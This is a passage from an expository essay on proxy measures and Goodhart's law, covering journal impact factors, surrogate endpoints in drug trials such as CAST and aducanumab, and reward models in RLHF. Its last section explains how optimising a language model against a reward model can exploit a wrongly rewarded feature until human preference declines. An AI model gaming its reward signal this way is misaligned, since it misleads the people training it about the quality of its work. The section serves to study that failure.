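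Signatories "support the adoption" of these practices, which is weaker than promising to follow them by some date, and the declaration sets no penalties. Cagan (2013) reports in *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* that the Company of Biologists, a publisher that backed the declaration, promised to show its journals' impact factors alongside other journal metrics. It did not promise to stop showing impact factors, and the declaration does not require that.

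The declaration's first recommendation has much the same effect as Scriven's relevance requirement, but the reasoning is different. Scriven would exclude the journal's name from a list of criteria even if it correlated perfectly with quality. The declaration's main argument is statistical, so it can be challenged on statistical grounds.

### Waltman and Traag's defence

In *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2021), Ludo Waltman and Vincent Traag, who study the measurement of science at Leiden University, reply to the argument that skewed citation counts make the impact factor a poor guide to individual articles. They distinguish an article's citations from its value, which nobody can observe directly. "Value" here means whatever the evaluator cares about, such as quality or usefulness. Skewness makes the impact factor a poor guide to an article's citations,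 but it makes it a poor guide to the article's value only if citations track value closely.

In one example, two journals publish 100 articles each. Journal A has 80 high-value articles and journal B has 20. An evaluator looking for the high-value articles can select either every article in the journal with the higher impact factor or every highly cited article.

In the first scenario, citations are fairly accurate: 90% of high-value articles become highly cited, and only 10% of low-value ones do. Journal A then has 74 highly cited articles to B's 26, so it has the higher impact factor. Selecting journal A's articles yields 80 high-value articles out of 100, while selecting the highly cited articles yields 90. In the second scenario, citations are noisier: 70% of high-value articles and 30% of low-value ones become highly cited. Journal A still has the higher impact factor, and selecting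 its articles still yields 80 high-value ones, but selecting the highly cited articles yields only 70.

From their counts we can also work out how likely an article is to have high value when the evaluator knows both its journal and its citations:

| Article | Accurate citations | Noisy citations |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, journal A | 97% | 90% |
| Little cited, journal A | 31% | 63% |
| Highly cited, journal B | 69% | 37% |
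| Little cited, journal B | 3% | 10% |

When citations are noisy, a little-cited article in the better journal is more likely to be good than a highly cited article in the other journal. In both scenarios, the journal adds information even after the citations are known, just as style did when a teacher's record was noisy.

Waltman and Traag then give two explanations of skewness, which the example leaves out. A journal's citations may be skewed because it publishes articles of very unequal value. Or its articles may be of similar value, but some collect far more citations largely by luck, since articles that already have citations tend to attract more. Under the second explanation, averaging over a whole journal mostly cancels the effects of luck. The impact factor is then a good estimate of the journal's average value, and each article's value is close to that average.

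Waltman and Traag tested the idea with a computer simulation of 2,000 articles and 20 journals. Each article has a value drawn from a lognormal distribution. Its authors submit it to the most prestigious journal first and move down the ranking after each rejection. Each journal estimates the value of the articles it receives, with some error, and accepts the 100 with the highest estimates. An article's citations are its value multiplied by a random factor. They fixed the overall spread of citations to match real data and varied how much of it came from value and how much from the random factor.

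Averaging over many articles greatly reduces the noise in citation counts. If value and noise each contribute half of the variance in the logarithm of citations, the citation counts of articles of equal value have a standard deviation of about 96% of their mean. For the average of 100 such articles, the standard deviation is about 10% of the mean.

Waltman and Traag then compared how well the impact factor and citations picked out the most valuable 10% of articles. When journals judged submissions perfectly, the impact factor did better however noisy the citations were. When journals judged very badly, citations always did better. In between, the impact factor did better once citations were noisy enough. A mixture of 25% impact factor and 75% citations beat citations alone unless citations had very little noise.

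They do not claim to know which scenario is closer to real science, and expect the answer to vary with the field, the journal and the time since publication. But the accurate-citation scenario is unrealistic for a new article, because even an excellent one has had little time to collect citations. Yves Gingras, one of the critics they quote, recommends looking at the citations an article receives over the next three to five years. Hiring committees usually have to judge new articles, though, and a committee that has to decide this month cannot wait for those citations.

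### Replies and evidence

When Waltman and Traag released a first version in 2017, specialists discussed it on a mailing list. Leydesdorff (2017) agreed that two arguments against the impact factor were skewness and the *ecological fallacy*, the error of inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group. Leydesdorff and two colleagues had earlier pointed out that a child in the best class of a school district can be weak at mathematics. The example shows that the inference can fail in a particular case, but the class is still evidence, because a child from the best class is more likely to be good at mathematics than a child from the worst.

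Wojick (2017) defended the impact factor with a simpler argument, that journals with high impact factors attract many submissions and reject most of them, so acceptance is itself a judgement on the article. Wilson (2017) asked whether many of those rejections are made by editors who are not qualified to referee the paper in detail. Wilson's question also matters for the statistical defence, because the impact factor loses its advantage in the simulation when journals select badly.

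Many other critics complained that the simulation was unrealistic. Waltman and Traag agreed, but replied that they aimed to show that skewness alone does not rule out using the impact factor for single articles. They seem right, since one coherent counterexample is enough to show this. Data are needed to determine whether a particular field resembles the counterexample.

The largest comparison suggests that the journal is a weak guide to an article's quality in most fields. Thelwall and colleagues compared REF scores for 96,031 articles with the average citation rates of their journals. Their citation measure is related to the impact factor but adjusts for field and reduces the influence of a few highly cited articles. The correlation between a journal's citation rate and an article's score ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across 27 broad fields. Among the narrower fields with enough articles, the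 highest was 0.54, in infectious diseases. The impact factor may be a weaker guide in some subjects. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) found almost no correlation in mathematics between a journal's impact factor and the estimated chance that its articles received the top REF score. Mathematics papers take longer to be cited, so the impact factor's two-year window includes few of their citations.

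These correlations could be too high or too low. REF reviewers could see where an article had appeared, and the journal's prestige may have raised their scores. But universities submitted an average of only 2.5 publications per full-time academic, presumably choosing good ones, and a narrower range of quality tends to lower a correlation. The weak results also do not show that citations would have been better. Waltman and Traag cite an analysis of the previous REF in which two journal-level measures and articles' own citations agreed with reviewers about equally well.

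### Fairness and researchers' behaviour

An indicator can be accurate and still be harmful to use. Cronin and Sugimoto, quoted by Waltman and Traag, regard the use of the impact factor for single articles as "as much a socio-technical as a statistical issue" because it changes how scientists behave. Waltman and Traag accept this and say that such use often seems highly problematic for that reason. Thelwall and colleagues cite studies in which a focus on journal impact pushed academics away from their preferred topics and from locally relevant research. The simulation cannot capture such effects because it fixes the value of every article before submission.

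Authors can also complain, as teachers could, that an evaluator marks them down for other people's results. The complaint is weaker here if reviewers placed each article in its journal on merit. It is stronger if an article ended up in a lesser journal because a reviewer made a mistake or because its specialty attracts few citations, and this then counts against the author again at every job application. Replacing the impact factor with citation counts would not necessarily help. Waltman and Traag expect similar harm from any article-level indicator that becomes as dominant as the impact factor.

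### Assessment reform in 2025 and 2026

Over 25,000 people and organisations have signed the declaration, according to DORA, the body that grew out of it. DORA's guide for research funders (2026) explains how to bring the reforms into each stage of the funding cycle. The groups carrying out the programme of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) first met in person in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Faire avancer la réforme* (2026).

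The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has also begun to look for alternatives. Its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (June 2026) invited proposals for indicators of rigour, data sharing, mentoring and collaboration, and acknowledged that current measures of success rely heavily on publication counts and citations. Cambridge University Press' *Supporting reform on research assessment* (2026) backs the NIH and reports that academic reward systems worldwide still tie careers to the number of articles published. Reformers have won considerable formal support, but thirteen years after the declaration the incentives seem to have changed much less.

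Some reformers now think that changing assessment alone will not be enough. *From interdependent movements to shared action* (Shawrav, 2026) lists overreliance on journal prestige among the problems that require joint reform of assessment and publishing. DORA issued the paper with several partners, including the Leiden centre where Waltman and Traag work (LaLIST, *Des initiatives interdépendantes à l’action concertée*, 2026). Clarivate continues to publish and adjust the impact factor, which since the 2025 release has excluded citations to and from retracted articles.

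### What the impact factor supports about one article

Suppose a committee knows only that an article is in the top quarter of its field by the citation rate of its journal. Assume the same elliptical cloud as in the earlier calculations, and take the REF reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. The chance that the article is also in the top quarter for quality is then about 30% at the weakest correlation Thelwall and colleagues found for a broad field, and about 45% at the strongest. An article picked at random would have a 25% chance.

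Committees more often have to compare candidates. Of two articles chosen at random from the same field, the one in the more highly cited journal would be better about 54% of the time at the weakest correlation and about 65% at the strongest. An article in a journal with a high impact factor is therefore somewhat more likely than average to be good, and perhaps worth reading first, but the impact factor is a poor reason to prefer one candidate to another. It is even less useful for comparing articles from different fields, since a mathematics journal with an impact factor of 2 may be among the best in its subject.

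## Drugs approved on laboratory measures instead of patient outcomes

People take medicines to live longer, feel better or be able to do more, but trials of new drugs often measure something else, such as the size of a tumour or the number of irregular heartbeats in a day. A measure used in place of how patients feel, function or survive is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Surrogates raise a problem that journals and teaching styles mostly do not raise as proxies, because a drug is meant to change the proxy. Even if patients with fewer irregular heartbeats live longer, a drug that reduces irregular heartbeats may not extend their lives. Researchers can often find out whether it does by giving the drug to a random half of the patients and counting the deaths in each half.

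### Why trials use surrogates

A trial that counts deaths can need far more patients than one that measures irregular heartbeats. Suppose 3% of patients die within ten months without treatment, and a drug would lower this to 2%. A trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Now suppose the same drug suppresses irregular heartbeats in 75% of patients, and 10% would have improved as much without it. A trial with fewer than 30 patients in total could detect that difference.

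Measuring patient outcomes can also take many years. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give the example of women treated after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein. It takes about 13 years for 20% of them to die, but only about six for 20% to have either died or had the cancer return. In chronic kidney disease, the outcome of interest, kidney failure, comes late. Odler and Fu (2024), in *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*, point out that trials measuring kidney failure have to recruit patients whose disease is already advanced, and that the results then depend on the few who get worse quickly.

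### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and two of them, encainide and flecainide, were already on sale in the United States. Suppressing the beats seemed likely to prevent some of the deaths.

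In 1982, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of four drugs and a placebo in 500 patients. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an entry on a clinical-trials website, the study was too small to determine whether any of the drugs affected mortality. If the five groups were the same size and 3% of patients died every ten months, each group would have had three or four deaths in a year.

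The institute then sponsored a much larger study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Before the main trial, each patient tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable recorder counted the beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. A drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure.

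In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and found that far more patients had died on encainide or flecainide than on placebo. The board found this "to its surprise," according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators stopped giving both drugs and published their final count in 1991. Journal Watch reports the same death totals.

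| After an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 report: patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| 1991 report: patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

In the first report, patients on the two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). In the final figures, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the investigators could not explain the deaths. Fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a trial that counted only those nonfatal events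 would have missed the harm.

Investigators continued to study moricizine in a follow-on trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they ended this trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

Encainide suppressed premature heartbeats, and patients with few premature beats had a better outlook than patients with many. A doctor could have known both facts before CAST, but it did not follow that a patient who took encainide would have the same outlook as someone who had few premature beats without it.

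### How a drug can improve a surrogate and still do harm

An invented example shows how this can happen. A trial gives 1,000 patients a placebo and 1,000 a drug. On placebo, 800 patients have frequent premature beats and 10% of them die, while 200 have few and 2% of them die. On the drug, only 200 patients have frequent premature beats and 800 have few. If the drug had no other effect, 10% of the 200 and 2% of the 800 would die, a total of 36 deaths compared with 84 on placebo.

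Now suppose the drug is also toxic to the heart in a way unrelated to premature beats, and that this adds 8 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

| Group | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, frequent beats | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Placebo, few beats | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Drug, frequent beats | 200 | 18% | 36 |
| Drug, few beats | 800 | 10% | 80 |

With the drug, 116 patients now die, compared with 84 without it. The drug still prevents 48 deaths by suppressing premature beats, but its toxicity causes 80. In both groups, patients with frequent premature beats still die more often than the others. A trial that measured only the beats would show the same excellent result whether or not the drug was toxic.

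Buyse and colleagues describe two ways besides toxicity that a surrogate can mislead. First, the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. If a badly damaged heart produces premature beats and also makes sudden death more likely, suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. Second, doctors may change a patient's treatment because of the surrogate. When a drug fails to clear a tumour before surgery, the doctor may prescribe stronger treatment afterwards, and if this works, patients on the less effective drug may live just as long. The surrogate then misleads even though it is a step towards the outcome.

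### Prentice's conditions

The statistician Ross Prentice had already worked out what it would take to rule such cases out. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a surrogate to support at least one inference. If a trial tests whether the treatment has any effect on the surrogate, that test should also be a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true outcome. The key condition for this is

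λ_T(t; S(t), x) = λ_T(t; S(t))

Here λ_T is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The condition means that once we know the history of a patient's surrogate, also knowing the treatment does not help us predict the patient's risk of the outcome. The surrogate screens off the treatment, as Scriven thought a teacher's record screens off the teacher's style. The invented drug fails this condition because patients with few premature beats have a 2% risk on placebo and a 10% risk on the drug.

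Prentice adds that the surrogate must have some bearing on the outcome:

λ_T(t; S(t)) ≠ λ_T(t)

Without this, any irrelevant measurement could qualify as a surrogate when a treatment does nothing. He also has to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate raise the risk for some patients exactly as much as they lower it for others.

Prentice's definition makes a surrogate valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice thinks it is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes, but would be useless in a trial of a preventive drug. The brand of a watch is likewise a better or worse indicator depending on which watches we compare, although Prentice requires much more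 than a good correlation.

Prentice's criterion is strict enough that even plausible surrogates have trouble meeting it. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer, instead of deaths, to evaluate screening with mammograms. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk is the same whether or not she was screened. Meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates, and cited a large trial in which changes in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol had not produced the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

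Researchers can check the key condition only in a trial that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, and by then they know the outcome. They also cannot prove the condition by finding no treatment effect beyond what the surrogate explains, since a small trial could easily miss one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for reporting trials that use surrogates, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

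### Validation across many trials

Statisticians now usually ask only whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, which they can test with data. They collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and estimate the treatment's effect on each. They plot one effect against the other, with one point for each comparison of treatments. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome. R² measures how close the points lie to the line, as the share of the variance in the effects on the outcome that the line accounts for.

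This *trial-level* association can be weak even when the association among individual patients is strong. Buyse and colleagues give the example of pathological complete response in breast cancer, which means that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue removed at surgery after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the rest (hazard ratio 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably reduce these events, and the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

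In chronic kidney disease, a laboratory measure tracked patient outcomes far more closely. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Researchers analysed 66 trials of 17 treatments, with 186,312 participants, to see whether slowing the decline in GFR over three years was associated with less kidney failure. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports an R² of 0.97 for this association. A treatment that slowed the decline by an extra 0.75 millilitres a minute per year (for a standard body size) was associated with a 23% lower hazard of the clinical outcome.

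That figure is impressive but probably makes the surrogate look better than it is. The clinical outcome included not only dialysis or a transplant but also a doubling of creatinine and a GFR below 15. The surrogate and the outcome therefore rely partly on the same blood test, which guarantees some agreement between them.

With R² in place of r², the formula used earlier for watches gives the share of the standard deviation that remains in each case:

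| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in GFR | Kidney failure | 66 | 0.97 | 17% |
| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 | 0.85 | 39% |
| Progression-free survival, colorectal cancer, older trials | Survival | 10 | 0.98 | 14% |
| Progression-free survival, colorectal cancer, newer analysis | Survival | 22 | 0.46 | 73% |
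| Complete response, breast cancer | Event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 | 98% |

So knowing its drug's effect on complete response hardly helps a company predict later relapses. The figures in the last column are slightly too favorable because they ignore the error in each R², which can be large with so few trials. The 0.85 for disease-free survival also comes from an analysis that left out one outlying trial.

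The two rows for colorectal cancer concern the same surrogate, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. It predicted survival well when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer once the cancer had grown. Buyse and colleagues suggest that it became less reliable as other effective treatments arrived, because later treatments increasingly affected how long patients lived. Nobody had tampered with the measure or optimised for it. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a validated surrogate may fail for a drug that works in a new way, which is often the kind of drug regulators most want to judge early.

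### How GRADE lowers the certainty of indirect evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) gives clinical guideline panels a standard way to record how much a surrogate weakens a conclusion. An international group of guideline specialists began developing it in 2000. A panel first lists the outcomes that matter to patients, then rates its certainty about the treatment's effect on each one as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating if the trials are at risk of bias, have inconsistent results, are too small to be precise, or are likely to be a biased selection of the trials that researchers ran.

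The remaining reason for lowering the rating is *indirectness*. Evidence is indirect when the patients, treatments or comparisons in the trials differ from those in the panel's question, or when the trials measured a surrogate instead of the outcome on the list. A panel normally lowers the rating by one level for a surrogate, and sometimes by two, but may leave it unchanged if the surrogate is exceptionally well established.

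GRADE comes close to putting Scriven's relevance requirement into practice. The panel does not list surrogates as outcomes, but it can use them as evidence about the outcomes it does list. It also rates its certainty in a particular conclusion, not a trial as a whole. If a panel had applied GRADE to encainide before CAST, using several large and faultless trials of the drug's effect on premature beats, it could have had high certainty that the drug suppressed the beats and moderate or low certainty that it prevented deaths.

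Even a rating of "moderate" would have been too high, since the true effect turned out to be in the opposite direction. GRADE has no formula for deciding whether to lower the certainty rating by one level or two. The panel has to judge how well the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trial-level evidence is very useful for this. If a new kidney drug works like the drugs already studied, a panel might reasonably accept a decline in GFR as the surrogate without lowering the rating, but it should lower the rating a lot when the surrogate is complete response.

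A trial that measures deaths can still be only indirect evidence about patients unlike those it enrolled. The CAST investigators concluded that neither drug should be used in patients like those in the trial, who had few or no symptoms, and said it was unknown whether the results applied to anyone else.

### Accelerated approval

Drug regulators have to decide whether a company may sell a drug, so they cannot simply report moderate certainty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two kinds of approval for drugs tested on surrogates. A surrogate "known to predict" clinical benefit can support full approval, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. LDL cholesterol, for example, is an accepted surrogate for heart attacks and strokes. A surrogate only "reasonably likely to predict" benefit can support *accelerated approval*, which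 comes with conditions.

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the HIV epidemic, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, sets out the terms. The condition must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Because the approval rests on a surrogate measure, the company must run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. Companies should not use this route if a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible. The label must describe any uncertainty about the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

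Patients may not learn much about the uncertainty from a drug's label. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reports that, under the FDA's labelling guidance, naming the surrogate on which the approval rests may be enough for some drugs, such as cancer drugs. Labels for other drugs may need to state which clinical benefits the FDA expects but has not yet established. An oncologist knows that "approved based on tumour response rate" does not mean that the drug prolongs life, but many patients probably do not.

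### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was that of aducanumab (Aduhelm), an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen launched at $56,000 a year. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Patients and their families want to preserve memory and the ability to manage daily life. Biogen had tested these outcomes directly in two large trials, and patients on the high dose declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not in the other. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, which the agency judged reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit.

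Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned over the decision. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a report for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of drugs, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) describe a congressional investigation that followed. The investigators raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around clinical evidence that was too weak for full approval.

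Using a proxy after an inconclusive direct test can be reasonable. The arithmetic for teachers showed that other evidence can help when a record is noisy, as it is when two trials conflict. But the proxy helps only if it is valid, and Biogen's trials were among the best evidence on whether amyloid was. The drug cleared amyloid in both trials but had no clear benefit in one, which should have lowered confidence in amyloid as a surrogate as well as in the drug. Trials of two other antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, have since found modestly slower decline, so amyloid looks like a better surrogate now than it did in 2021. Those trials did not settle whether aducanumab works, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial without an answer.

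Most accelerated approvals rely on a surrogate because results on the outcome will take years. In this case, the company already had those results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people in the industry, health insurance and elsewhere, who regarded accelerated approval in such cases as a "salvage option" and a bad sign for whether a drug would eventually earn full approval.

### Whether the confirmation arrives

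Accelerated approval depends on confirmatory trials, which have often been late. In 2022 government inspectors found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these drugs had trials past their original completion dates. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else.

Congress responded in late 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval, making companies report progress every 180 days, and giving the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. In January 2025 the FDA issued another draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The law firm Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that enrolment will generally need to have started, though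 the draft sets no minimum number of patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that companies, insurers and patient groups had received the changes well, but that disputes over prices and access continued. As of May 2026, the FDA had still not finalised its 2024 guidance, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

Even a confirmatory trial that finishes on time may not show whether patients benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that more than half of cancer drugs' conversions from accelerated to full approval are based on surrogates. In those cases one surrogate has confirmed another, and the drug loses its warning label although nobody has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Regular approvals also rely on surrogates. A JAMA study, summarised in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*,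 found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates.

A later trial that measures survival can contradict the result that led to a drug's approval. The FDA approved olaparib in December 2014 for some patients with ovarian cancer because tumours had shrunk in a study of 137 patients with no comparison group. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* describes the confirmatory trial, which randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy and found worse survival on olaparib. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug for that use.

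### Patients who cannot wait

The case for surrogates is that patients die while trials run. Half of the drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2021 have converted to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years, which is too long for a patient with a year to live. Early access brought patients the first HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck estimates that its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under traditional approval.

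Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, tried to add up the gains and losses from 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, had received the drugs early. Using survival results from the trials, they calculated a gain of 76,164 years of life, or about five months per patient on average, which is a considerable benefit for people with advanced cancer.

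The gain in survival was very uneven. Three approvals, for pembrolizumab and pemetrexed in lung cancer and nivolumab in melanoma, produced 68% of it. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use in which it prolonged survival, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Since 80% received a drug that the FDA converted to regular approval, at least 35% must have received one that was converted without evidence of longer survival. The extra cost to Medicare averaged $263,371 per year of life gained, and ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The estimate of the gain may be somewhat high, because when Naci and colleagues could not tell which of several uses a prescription was for, they assigned it to one that prolonged survival.

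These results support the defence as a policy but are less reassuring about any single drug. A regulator who approves 90 uses can expect a few large successes to make up for many disappointments, but a patient takes one drug, and on these figures the chance that it was a drug that prolonged survival was a little under half. That may well be a chance worth taking for a patient with no other treatment left, provided that the doctor explains that the benefit is uncertain.

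The patients in CAST, by contrast, had few or no symptoms, and 97% of those on placebo were still alive after ten months. They could have waited for a trial that counted deaths, and had far more to lose than to gain by relying on the surrogate. The law on accelerated approval reflects this difference, since it requires the FDA to consider how severe a condition is and whether other treatments exist. Both factors affect how much evidence a patient can reasonably demand before taking the drug, though neither makes the surrogate a better predictor.

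## Reward models that stand in for human preference

A developer who wants a chatbot to give helpful and accurate answers cannot ask people to check every answer during training. The developer therefore trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The score is a proxy for people's preferences, and training puts far more pressure on it than a hiring committee puts on a journal's impact factor, because training generates huge numbers of answers and shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well. Researchers can also set how hard they optimise, which let Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measure Goodhart's law under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

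### How a model learns from people's choices

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. A good summary, as they defined it, faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The training had three steps:

1. Paid labellers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The published dataset has 64,832 such comparisons.
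2. A reward model learned to predict the choices. It gives each summary a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88%.
3. The summarising model, known as the *policy*, wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

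In the third step the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty:

*r*(y) − λ log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes summary y, π₀(y) is the probability that it would have done so before reinforcement learning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's summaries is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy has not changed. The penalty keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

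People preferred summaries from a small model trained with a reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same method to general requests. Labellers preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from a version of GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

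Researchers use reward models as a proxy because human comparisons are expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for comparisons on 10,000 instructions, or about 30 cents each. At that price, finding the best of 1,000 answers to one question by knockout would take 999 comparisons and cost about $300. A reward model can score the same answers for almost nothing.

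When Stiennon and colleagues kept optimising against their reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's choices.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

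- *Regressional*: choosing items with a high proxy score also chooses items with lucky errors. The student with the top mark in a large class is probably good at the subject, but probably also had a good day.
- *Extremal*: very high proxy scores occur in conditions where nobody has observed how the proxy relates to merit. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. It may then favour length far beyond the point where more words help.
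- *Causal*: somebody changes the proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign. A teacher who alters pupils' marks does not teach them anything.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own respond to the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras.

Scriven's warning that indicators are easily corrupted concerns adversarial Goodhart effects. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selecting on a proxy, even without deception. A proxy can also lose its value when nobody is optimising it, as progression-free survival did in colorectal cancer.

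### Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. There is no exact formula for this expected maximum, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways of computing it.

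If the correlation between score and merit is 0.6, the winner's expected merit is 0.6 × 3.24, or about 1.9, by the formula *rz* from the discussion of watches. An evaluator who could observe merit directly would have found a candidate with a merit of 3.24.

| Candidates | Expected proxy score of the winner | Expected merit of the winner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
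| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

As more answers compete, the winner's score overstates its merit by a larger margin, but its expected merit also rises. If regressional error were the only problem, more optimisation would bring smaller and smaller gains but would not make the answers worse on average. The decline that Stiennon and colleagues found must therefore have another cause.

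### How optimisation can break an accurate proxy

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows one possible cause. A model has three possible answers to a question. It gives a good answer (acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability, but the bad answer gets an extra 0.4 for a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

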